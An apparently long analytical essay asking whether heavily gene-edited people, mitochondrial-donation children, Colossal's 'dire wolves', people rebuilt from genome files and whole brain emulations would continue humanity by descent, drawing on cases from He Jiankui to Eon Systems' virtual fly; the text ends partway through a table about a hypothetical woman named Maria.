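In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He targeted CCR5, the gene for a receptor that HIV uses to infect white blood cells. Some people, mostly of European descent, have a natural version of the gene that lacks 32 DNA letters, and those with two copies resist most strains of the virus. The twins' father had HIV and their mother did not. Wang and Yang point out that fertility clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the girls had little to gain from the edits.

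He Jiankui's team let the cells rejoin the cut ends of CCR5 without trying to reproduce the natural 32-letter deletion. This produced versions of the gene whose effects nobody could predict. The team tested cells from 19 edited embryos, and 12 of the embryos still had unedited copies of the gene. According to the data He Jiankui presented, Lulu had one normal copy and one with 15 letters missing, while both of Nana's copies had changed. Since Lulu has a normal copy, she can probably catch HIV.

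*Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* describes signs of mosaicism in both girls, so their edits probably varied from cell to cell. Lulu's embryo seems to have contained some unedited cells, some with the 15-letter deletion and some with a large insertion of unknown content. The twins can pass on an edit only if cells carrying it went on to form their eggs.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and Chinese state media reported the birth of a third child with an edited genome. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

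### Edits and ordinary mutations

The DNA that parents pass on also changes naturally. A child typically has about 60 to 70 single-letter mutations that neither parent had, whereas He Jiankui meant to change one gene. Existing differences between people are far larger. According to *Is selecting better than modifying*, an average person's genome differs from the standard reference genome at 4.1 to 5 million sites. If descent required exact copying, no child would descend from its parents.

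The number of changes is a poor guide to their effects, however. Most new mutations make no noticeable difference, whereas scientists choose genes to edit because changing them has an effect. A single wrong letter of DNA can cause a fatal disease, and an unintended cut may delete thousands of letters. An edit can be much more dangerous than a typical mutation and still leave the child as closely descended from her parents as any other child.

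### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondrial donation, a heritable intervention, is already legal in a few countries. Mitochondria supply cells with energy, and harmful variants in their DNA, which comes from the mother, can cause severe and often fatal disease. In one method, pronuclear transfer, clinicians fertilise the mother's egg and a healthy donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg. The child has chromosomes from the couple and mitochondrial DNA almost entirely from the donor. The United Kingdom has allowed mitochondrial donation since 2015 and Australia since 2022, according to *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*.

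British doctors reported the first results in 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* describes 22 women who were treated, eight of whom became pregnant. Eight babies had been born, including one pair of twins, and one pregnancy was continuing. The harmful variant ranged from undetectable to 16 percent of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood, at least 77 percent lower than in the mothers' fertilised eggs. All eight babies were healthy at birth. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* adds that one later developed high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away by itself. All eight were developing normally, but they are too few to show that the method is safe.

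A girl born this way will pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her children, and her daughters will pass it to theirs. Descendants who use this DNA to trace their all-female line will arrive at the donor's ancestors, not those of the woman who raised the girl. They descend from the couple through the rest of the genome. British law doesn't treat the donor as a parent, but someone who cares about family lines might. Either way, the girl is a biological descendant of humanity, because all three contributors are human.

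### Treaties to protect the species

The main binding treaty against germline editing is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which the United Kingdom never signed. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. *Germline engineering and human rights* points out that this forbids even an edit that would spare a family a lethal condition. The convention's explanatory notes warn that misuse of biology and medicine could endanger "not only the individual but the species itself".

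UNESCO's non-binding Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, also from 1997, describes the genome as the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and cites germline interventions as an example of practices that could be contrary to human dignity. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, UNESCO's bioethics committee wanted to safeguard the integrity of the human species. But the declaration also describes the genome as evolving by nature, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it intact.

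The American legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a stricter treaty in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would have required member countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that someone had intentionally given a heritable change, however small.

Some of their reasons have little to do with species. They argue that editing is an unsafe experiment on children, and that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humans without the agreement of a body that represents everyone. Their most distinctive argument is that editing could lead to conflict. They expect successful editing to produce a new species of "posthumans", who may regard ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and they think ordinary people might attack first. The biologist Lee Silver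 had already predicted a division into two species, the "GenRich" and the "naturals".

Their fear of conflict is reasonable, but belonging to the same species is a weak safeguard, since humans have committed every genocide so far against other humans. Whether one group sees another as its equal seems to matter more. Governments could also address the danger without banning every edit. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* discusses a proposal by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, to permit heritable editing only where it could not reasonably be expected to increase social division.

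Annas and colleagues regard sexual reproduction as a fundamental characteristic of being human, but they accept that cloning might be beneficial if a catastrophe made everyone sterile. In that case, they seem to care more about the survival of the human line than about keeping it unaltered.

### Is there a human genome to protect?

Critics such as the bioethicist Eric Juengst reply that a species has no fixed genome to protect. *Should we modify future persons and our entire species genetically* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) calls the opposing view genetic essentialism, which treats a snapshot of a changing genome as if it were permanent. The history of our species supports the critics. When modern humans had children with Neanderthals, they brought far more unfamiliar DNA into the gene pool than He Jiankui did, and we don't think they damaged humanity.

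The philosopher John Harris adds that people already take in biological material from other species through food, vaccines and animal transplants. This argument is weaker, since such material does not normally change what their children inherit. *Is selecting better than modifying* argues more convincingly that editing out a disease would replace one version of a gene with another that healthy people already have, so no new gene would enter the population.

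These replies defeat the claim that any heritable change harms the species, but they leave open whether a large enough change could. A town can survive having all its buildings replaced one by one over centuries, but not having its valley flooded for a reservoir. Someone who worries about heavy editing can accept that the genome has always changed and still ask how different edited people might become.

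### Editing many sites at once

Most common diseases depend on many DNA variants, each with a small effect. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much a person's risk would fall if clinicians edited the ten variants with the largest effects on a disease.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
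| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The predicted fall in risk is steepest for diabetes and heart disease because some protective variants are rare. Nearly everyone has two copies of the riskier version, and editing would replace both. Five edits would lower average LDL cholesterol, a cause of heart disease, by about five standard deviations. Parents who instead chose among unedited embryos would need tens of thousands of them to shift a trait by one standard deviation.

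Visscher and colleagues think editing on this scale might be possible in about 30 years, but they list many reasons the results would be worse than predicted. Their model assumes that variants associated with a disease cause it, but geneticists have established this for very few variants. If the two most important variants for coronary artery disease turned out to have no effect, the predicted reduction would be less than a third as large. A variant that protects against one disease can also raise the risk of another, and a large change to any trait may harm fertility or survival. In a commentary in *Nature*, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called embryo editing against disease unsafe and unproven.

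Although speculative, the model weakens the assurance that edits would introduce nothing new. Every variant in it already exists in the population, but the combinations could produce people unlike anyone who has ever lived. If a trait follows a bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million is at least five standard deviations below average. About one in 12 trillion would be that far below average on two unrelated traits, and far fewer than 12 trillion people have ever lived.

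Some combinations of variants are less rare. Visscher and colleagues calculate that about one person in two billion has all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's disease by chance, so a few such people may be alive now. Nobody would think them less human for it, and an edited child with the same variants could hardly be less human either. Editing therefore can't by itself put someone outside humanity.

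### Companies, moratoriums and current law

After He Jiankui's announcement, a group of scientists including Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier called for a moratorium on heritable editing. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium.

Investors, however, have shown interest in embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that considered developing it for pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports that Origin tests its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos.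 Tie hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the American ban.

The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told NPR that Origin was giving people false hope and might set the field back by rushing. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing, doubts that companies like these are honest about their motives and thinks their real business is improving babies. Tie says that Origin's only interest is helping people have healthy children.

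The law has changed little so far. About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing, according to Hunt. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos, and the ban was still in force in late September 2026. The United Kingdom allows mitochondrial donation but does not allow clinics to implant embryos with edited nuclear DNA.

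Families who want editing often want it because they care about descent. Nicole Ezra, who donated embryos to Origin with her husband Asaf, has an inherited condition that causes growths in the digestive system and often leads to cancer. The couple could avoid passing it on by adopting or using a donor egg, but they have instead tried to find an unaffected embryo through IVF. Nicole told NPR, "I want to have my biological children." For them, editing is a way to have genetically related children without the disease.

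### Editing until interbreeding fails

Suppose a community makes ten new edits to every child's genome, in addition to the edits the child inherits, and continues for 200 generations, or about 6,000 years. Eventually, these edited people can no longer have children with ordinary humans.

This could happen even if every generation was healthy. A new DNA variant at one site may clash with the old variant at another. The edited people never experience the clash because their ancestors replaced the old variant. But a child with one edited and one unedited parent inherits both variants and may be infertile. Each new edit could clash with the old version of any site the community edited earlier, so after n edits there are about n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might clash. Suppose one pair in 100,000 does.

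| Generations | Total edits | Possible pairs | Expected clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 500 | 124,750 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 5 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 20 |

If 20 clashes are enough to make all mixed children infertile, the community has become a separate species under the interbreeding definition. Both the clash rate and the number of clashes that causes infertility are invented. But biologists do expect the number of possible clashes to grow roughly with the square of the number of changes, so fertility problems could appear quite suddenly after a long period without any. For this to happen, most of the edits would have to introduce new variants. If the community used only variants that are already common, clashes would be rare, because those variants have long existed alongside the old ones in the same families.

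The edited people would still descend from us in every sense except membership of *Homo sapiens*. If each of their 2,000 edits changes one letter in both copies of a chromosome, the edits change about 4,000 letters in total. Natural mutation, at 65 mutations per generation, would change about 13,000 letters over the same period. More than 99.99 percent of their DNA would still be an exact copy of ours.

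Suppose all the edits protect against disease. The edited people talk, joke and raise families as we do, and some marry unedited people and adopt children. It would be odd to say humanity had ended among them. A second community makes only 20 edits, all in one generation, but accidentally leaves its children unable to use language or care about anyone. Those children could still interbreed with us, but if every child on Earth were like them, we would have lost far more than if every child had the first community's edits.

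Both communities descend from us, so the descent criterion can't explain why the second is the greater loss. Judged by the number of edits or the ability to interbreed, the first would be the greater loss. We judge the second case worse because of what the children are like. Someone who believes that heavy editing could end humanity must therefore add to descent, or replace it with, a human type, meaning a set of traits that descendants have to keep.

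### Does design break descent?

A defender of descent might answer that the problem is design. Parents who edit a child's genome decide part of what she will be instead of leaving her genes to chance. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that this element of chance is fundamental to how we understand ourselves as moral agents. The defender could add that descent means having children rather than designing them, so a heavily edited population would be humanity's product and not its offspring.

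This would explain, without appealing to a human type, why an edit matters more than a mutation. But *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* reports that critics accuse Habermas of exaggerating the power of genes and neglecting how social life shapes character. Parents already make deliberate choices about a child's language, religion and schooling, and these often have larger effects than a few edits would.

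Suppose two heavily edited people conceive a child without a clinic's help. The child inherits a random selection of their variants, as any child does. The argument then strangely implies that humanity ended with the parents, because their genomes were designed, and began again with their child, even though she has the same kind of genome. The argument is stronger when scientists write an entire genome from scratch, because the child might then have no biological parents.

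Someone who cares only about descent may even have reason to favour editing. In *Enhancing the species*, Gyngell argues that improving humanity's long-term viability may be desirable, and considers how genetic engineering could help. If a virus left every future child infertile unless clinicians altered one gene, refusing to edit would end the human line. Annas and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit that edit, though their exception for cloning suggests that they would probably want to amend the treaty to allow it.

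A descent criterion also protects edited children better than a criterion based on a human type. Annas and colleagues base human rights on membership of the species and worry that altered people might lose those rights. If membership depended on having a certain kind of genome or certain abilities, somebody would have to decide who qualified, and eugenicists have shown how much harm such decisions can do. If being born to human parents is enough, Lulu and Nana are human whatever He Jiankui did to their genes, and nobody has to sequence their DNA to establish this.

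## Organisms built from a genetic record

An embryo comes from its parents' cells even if a clinic edits it heavily. But a scientist could make an organism from a record of a species' genome after the species had died out. That organism would descend from the lost species if copying the information in a genome is enough for descent, but not if descent requires a physical chain of reproduction, in which every living thing grows from part of an earlier one.

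### Colossal's wolves

Dire wolves were large predators that lived in North America until about 13,000 years ago. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, said in *Colossal Announces World’s First De-Extinction* that it had brought them back, and presented three white pups named Romulus, Remus and Khaleesi.

To reconstruct the dire wolf genome, Colossal's scientists extracted DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old. Gedman, Morrill Pirovich and colleagues (2025) describe the reconstruction in *On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf*. Ancient DNA survives in short, damaged fragments, so the team matched the fragments to a grey wolf's genome, corrected that genome wherever the fragments differed, and repeated the process six times. The result differed from the grey wolf's genome in 14,569,091 places, and about 17 percent of it was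 still blank. The team, many of whom work for Colossal, also estimated that the dire wolf and grey wolf lines separated about 4.5 million years ago. They released these results as a preprint, before peer review.

None of the fossil DNA went into the pups. The scientists took cells from a grey wolf's blood and edited 20 sites in 14 genes. Fifteen of the edits reproduced dire wolf variants, and the other five imitated dire wolf traits by different means. For example, the dire wolf's own pigment variants might have made a grey wolf deaf or blind, so the team whitened the coat by disabling two other genes. They moved the nuclei of edited cells into eggs without nuclei, and dogs carried the embryos. Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started* reports that the eggs came from dogs, but Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reports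 that they came from grey wolves. If they were dog eggs, the pups probably have dog mitochondria.

The pups are grey wolves by descent. They have no dire wolf ancestor, and their 15 dire wolf variants make up about one in a million of the differences between the grey wolf and dire wolf genomes. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, has described them as "grey wolves with 20 edits". She defends the name "dire wolf" using the morphological definition of a species, which classifies animals by appearance. A company spokesperson still told Live Science that Colossal had brought back the dire wolf.

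The appeal to appearance is doubtful too. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) specialist group on wild dogs, wolves and foxes rejected the company's claim in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025). The group saw no evidence that the pups differed physically from grey wolves or resembled dire wolves, and it noted that little can be known about an extinct animal's behaviour. It also denied that the pups were proxies, meaning substitutes that fill an extinct species' place in nature. The mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are gone, and grey wolves now occupy the niche.

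Colossal reported in June 2025 that Romulus and Remus were about 20 percent heavier than ordinary grey wolves of their age. Weight alone doesn't show that they are closer to dire wolves, since a Great Dane can also be heavier than a grey wolf. Tom Gilbert, a co-author of the preprint and an adviser to Colossal, thinks a real dire wolf would have looked like "a slightly larger coyote".

Love Dalén, another adviser, called the dispute a storm in a teacup about a common name, but it was also about Colossal's claim to have reversed an extinction. Philip Seddon, who chaired the IUCN working group on proxies, told Science Media Centre NZ that the animals were genetically modified wolves and that extinction is still permanent.

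Colossal has since added two pups, Baer and Ghost, from a second grey wolf's cells. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026) reports that the company wants a population that can breed on its own. The company will need female donors, because both donors so far were male, and Khaleesi, who looks female, has male chromosomes and can't reproduce. If the plan works, the animals will found their own lineage, but it will descend from the donor wolves.

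### What if the scientists had made every edit?

Suppose Colossal had a complete dire wolf sequence and made all 14.6 million changes to a grey wolf's genome. The pup would have the genome and, presumably, the body of a dire wolf, but its cells would come from a grey wolf's cells. If an edited child descends from her parents no matter how many letters of her genome a clinic changes, then this pup descends from a grey wolf.

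Suppose that scientists start with a chimpanzee's cell and edit it until its genome matches a particular woman's. They clone the cell, and a human surrogate gives birth to a girl. If descent depends only on the chain of cells, the girl is the offspring of a chimpanzee and has no human ancestors. This conclusion seems implausible because almost everything that distinguishes her from a chimpanzee came from a human genome.

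Someone who insists on the chain of cells could answer that so much editing breaks her descent from the chimpanzee without making her a descendant of anything else. But then descent depends on where the information in a genome comes from, as well as which cell it is in.

### Synthetic human chromosomes

No laboratory can yet write a whole human genome. In 2025 the medical charity Wellcome announced its support for the Synthetic Human Genome project, which aims to develop the tools to do so. According to Progress Educational Trust, the project has £10 million and involves five British universities. Its researchers hope to build one synthetic chromosome, about 2 percent of a person's DNA, within five to ten years. Wellcome describes building a complete genome as an even greater challenge.

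According to the Science Museum, the researchers plan to move a chromosome from a human cell into a mouse cell, rewrite it there, and put it into another human cell. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Transplant of human chromosomes marks first step in genome synthesis project* lists the purposes as understanding how the genome works and developing cell-based treatments. The researchers do not aim to make a baby, and pharmaphorum's *Controversial project aims to make artificial human genomes* reports that they have promised not to try to create synthetic life.

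While a human chromosome is in a mouse cell, mouse enzymes copy it every time the cell divides. Most people would still call it a human chromosome when it comes out, so descent doesn't seem to depend much on whose cell does the copying.

### Children of embryos

Another technique, in vitro gametogenesis, keeps the chain of cells intact but could remove people from it. Scientists using it grow eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells, such as skin cells first turned into stem cells. It works in mice. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan reported mouse pups with two fathers, from eggs grown from male cells, though only 7 of 630 embryos became pups.

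Human cells have proved harder to work with. So far, researchers have grown only early precursors of human eggs and sperm. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon instead put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard half of the chromosomes. About 9 percent of the fertilised eggs survived for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. A healthy birth by either method still seems some way off.

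Stem cells can also come from embryos. In *Orphaned at Conception* (2012), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered a child conceived from eggs or sperm that scientists had made from embryos' stem cells. If both the egg and the sperm came from embryos, her genetic parents would never have been born. Sparrow later discussed repeating this process in the laboratory for many generations. If a girl had nine generations of embryos behind her, her closest ancestors who had been born would be ten generations back, and there could be up to 1,024 of them.

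This girl clearly descends from humans. Every cell in her history came from an earlier human cell, and each generation mixed the DNA of two earlier organisms in the usual way. So if genealogical descent means a chain of parents and children, "parent" has to include an embryo that never became a person. Descent then depends on a chain of reproducing organisms, whether or not they grew up or knew they had offspring.

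### The embryo and the file

Suppose a vault holds a frozen human embryo and a computer file of its complete DNA sequence. A thousand years after humans die out, a machine thaws the embryo and grows it in an artificial womb. It also makes the DNA in the file from simple chemicals, puts it in a cell that it has assembled from scratch, and grows a second child. The girls are as alike as identical twins. The first girl's parents died a thousand years ago, but the second girl has no parents because she was rebuilt from the file.

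A genome file is easier to produce than a living cell. In August 2026 geneticists published the first complete sequence of one person's genome to include both parents' sets of chromosomes (Zhang 2026, *迄今最全质量最高的人类基因组序列构建完成*). As of May 2026, nobody had assembled a cell from separate parts that could reproduce itself (Xinhua, *China-led initiative unveils Asia's first 10-year roadmap for synthetic cell research*). Scientists who write a genome usually put it into an existing cell whose own DNA they have removed. If no human cell remained, a machine that couldn't build a cell from parts would have to use one from another animal, and the children it produced would be in the same position as the girl with the chimpanzee's cell.

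Under the genealogical version of the descent criterion, the first girl continues humanity and the second does not. The genetic version gives no clear answer about the second girl, because it requires DNA "copied from an ancestor" without specifying how. She fails if a cell has to do the copying, but passes if any faithful copying will do. In that case she has the same genetic parents as the first girl, since half of her sequence comes from each of them.

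The settlers fail the genetic version of the criterion on both readings because, although their genes match ours, nobody copied their DNA from ours. The looser reading therefore separates two populations that would look the same in any laboratory.

### Can a species return after extinction?

The species-lineage version depends on a debate about de-extinction, which Brigandt surveys. The philosopher Leonard Finkelman argued that whether a recreated organism belongs to the extinct species depends on how we define a species. If organisms belong to the same species because they look alike or have similar genes, a close enough copy belongs to the old species, and the second girl is *Homo sapiens*. If a species is a lineage held together by reproduction, it ends at extinction, and a later organism that matches it would begin a new lineage.

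Much then depends on what counts as reproduction. Monika Piotrowska has examined whether cloning could connect new animals to an extinct lineage by descent. The best real example is the bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees. After the last one died, scientists put DNA from its frozen cells into goats' eggs, and one kid was born but died within minutes. The kid had no bucardo mother in the usual sense, but its nucleus came from a bucardo's cell, whereas the dire wolf pups' nuclei did not come from a dire wolf's. If cloning is a kind of reproduction, the bucardo lineage was interrupted and then resumed with the kid.

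Another possibility, which Finkelman has explored with Helena Siipi, is that a species could remain extinct while having living members. The second girl might then be human even though humanity was still extinct. Similarly, an order of monks might be defunct even if one old monk is still alive.

The table shows whether each organism descends from the extinct or original population on each version.

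| Case | Genealogical | Genetic, if cells must do the copying | Genetic, if any copying counts | Species lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossal's pups, from dire wolves | No | No | Only for 15 variants | No |
| Cloned bucardo | Yes, if cloning is reproduction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if cloning is reproduction |
| Child of embryos | Yes, if an embryo can be a parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Girl from the frozen embryo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a lineage can survive frozen |
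| Girl from the file | No | No | Yes | No, unless copying a record is reproduction |

### Why should a cell have to make the copy?

Almost none of the atoms in an adult's DNA came from her parents. Her body built the DNA out of food, using the existing strands as templates. She inherits a pattern from her ancestors, and it lasts because cells keep copying it. A sequencing machine, a file and a DNA synthesiser can also copy the pattern, with more steps between the original and the copy.

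The evolutionary argument for treating species as lineages doesn't rule out descent through the file either. It assumes that selection works only if each generation is in causal contact with the one before. Suppose the second girl carries a variant that protects her from malaria. She has it because people with that variant survived malaria thousands of years ago and passed it on until it entered the file. The first girl's resistance has the same history, while a settler with the identical variant has it for some other reason. If inheritance requires only causal contact, the second girl has inherited from us.

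An egg supplies mitochondria, membranes and proteins as well as DNA, and a DNA sequence leaves these out. A better record could include them, though, and a girl built from it would still have no living link to anyone. A more serious difficulty is that the generations need not come in order. A machine with a large enough archive could build a woman after her granddaughter, or build the same woman fifty times. Children come after their parents and differ from them, so making people from files looks more like reprinting old books than having a family. But the rebuilt people could have children in the ordinary way, and their generations would come in order from then on, so the objection applies only to the first generation.

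A defender of the descent criterion therefore has to decide whether copied information is enough for descent. If it is, humanity's line can continue for a thousand years as data in a computer, and it is hard to see why the information must end up as DNA again. The computer might write the same genes in an artificial molecule that cells could read equally well, and the people who grew from it would be just like us. If that change of medium doesn't matter, the defender has to explain why other changes do, and why genes should count when other information copied from humans, such as the structure of a brain, does not.

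If copied information is not enough, the second girl does not continue humanity, though she and her sister might never learn which of them came from the file. Suppose the vault had held only files, and the machine had built a million people, taught them our languages from recordings and left them to run their own towns. A defender of the descent criterion would have to say that these people do not continue humanity. If descent is also sufficient, the defender would have to say that a line of our descendants that had evolved into something like sponges does continue humanity.

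## Whole brain emulations

A whole brain emulation would be a working copy of one person's brain on a computer. If the copy were accurate enough, it would have that person's memories and character, but it would have no genome and would not have been born. An emulation of a woman would remember her first day at school and lose its temper over the same things she did, so it would be more like her than a daughter would be. The descent criterion still counts the daughter as continuing humanity and excludes the emulation.

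### How to emulate a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

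To make an emulation, scientists would first preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its structure. They would then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Slicing destroys the brain, so with present methods the original person has to be dead. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show the connections between cells. It can also label proteins that electron microscopes miss.

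Next, software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs. Scientists have to estimate those responses from molecular labels and recordings of living brains. This may be the hardest step, because nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. For human brains, Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers will have to use rules learned from small animals to predict cells' behavior from their structure.

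Finally, a computer runs the model and connects it to a simulated or robotic body. Researchers compare the model's behaviour and neural activity with the original's, and go back to earlier steps when the two don't match.

### Progress by late 2026

Researchers have mapped complete connectomes only for small animals. In September 2026 they published one for a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) counts 166,691 neurons in the male fly's connectome. A map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024.

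| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map | Most ambitious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, for a few behaviours |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Nearly 10 million cortical neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

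Mapping the male fly's connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years, so software will have to do almost all the work. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

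Estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse brain vary widely. A 2023 report for Wellcome suggested it could take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that newer methods could do it in about five years for $100 million, while researchers cited by MIT's McGovern Institute expect it to take 10 to 15 years.

Brain models can be much larger than the wiring maps they are based on. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses, built from databases of cell types and connections instead of one mouse's complete wiring. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was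 far too coarse to show individual cells, so the model could not have reproduced whatever that researcher's synapses stored.

### The disputed fly upload

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", as Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports.

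Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the company's method. The brain model, which Philip Shiu and his colleagues published in 2024, has about 140,000 "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its charge reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 10 and, at each step, loses a fifth of its charge and receives an input of 3. Its charge rises from 3 to 5.4, 7.3, 8.9 and then 10.1, so it fires at the fifth step. With an input of 1.5, its charge would never exceed 7.5, so it would not fire.

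When virtual dust lands on the fly, the program activates touch neurons in the antennae. Activity spreads through the connectome to a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. The program translates these neurons' activity into a command such as "groom", and a separate controller moves the body. The program updates the brain and body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon's model uses only a handful. The model also includes the fly's visual system, although Eon says that what the virtual fly sees has little effect on what it does.

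Critics say the video shows little about the brain model, because the controllers can already make the body walk. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the connectome merely switches between ready-made routines. The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made a similar point by connecting a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and training the combination to walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says a random network might also produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

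Eon's model also lacked a nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *The cyborg fly* (2026) uses newer connectomes that include the nerve cord. It reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body, but that coordination still needs stand-ins.

The foundation also asks whether an upload carries the memories of an individual animal. Eon's fly does not, because its brain model largely leaves out learning; it also largely leaves out hormones and internal states such as hunger. Even a perfect version of such a model might reproduce a generic fly rather than a particular one. The case for emulations as humanity's successors depends on copying individual people, which nobody has come close to doing.

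### A population of copies

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts what would happen if emulations, which he calls ems, became cheap before anyone could build human-level AI in another way. Employers could copy their best workers as often as they liked, so Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. Many ems would be "spurs", copies made for a task lasting a few hours and then ended or retired. Competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. The forecast applies economic theory to a technology that does not exist, and Hanson doesn't claim that everyone would like the result.

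Lines of descent among ems would be much simpler than ours. An em copied ten times in succession still has only one original, because Hanson assumes that nobody can merge two minds. Two clans would therefore remain separate for as long as they existed, whereas human families soon come to share descendants. A person who was never scanned would belong to no clan.

If 800 of the eight billion people alive today became originals and were copied until there were eight billion ems, one person in ten million would have a clan, and the average clan would have ten million members. Earlier in this report, a few thousand survivors of a catastrophe seemed enough for humanity to continue. But those survivors would have children, each of them someone new, while copies of the same person differ only through what happens to them after copying.

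An em (a whole brain emulation) resembles its original more than a child resembles a parent, but a population of ems might resemble humanity less than a population of children would. It might have no infants, few kinds of personality and millions of people with the same memories because they were copied from the same original. If continuing humanity requires resemblance, it matters whether each successor must resemble one of us or the whole population must resemble ours.

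This objection applies to Hanson's forecast more than to emulation itself. If everyone were scanned and copied only once, the population would be as varied as ours. Ems might also have children if a computer could simulate an embryo's growth from the DNA sequences of two originals.

### Maria's family tree

Suppose Maria gives birth to a daughter, Nora. When Maria dies at 60, a laboratory scans her brain and starts two emulations, Maria-1 and Maria-2, in simulated bodies. Maria-1 goes back to her old job as a teacher, and Maria-2 takes up architecture. Ten years later the laboratory copies Maria-2 to make Maria-3. Meanwhile, Nora has a son, Omar.

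| | Maria's DNA | Maria's memories | Descends from Maria by birth | Descends from Maria if copying counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Half | None | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | About a quarter | None | Yes | Yes |
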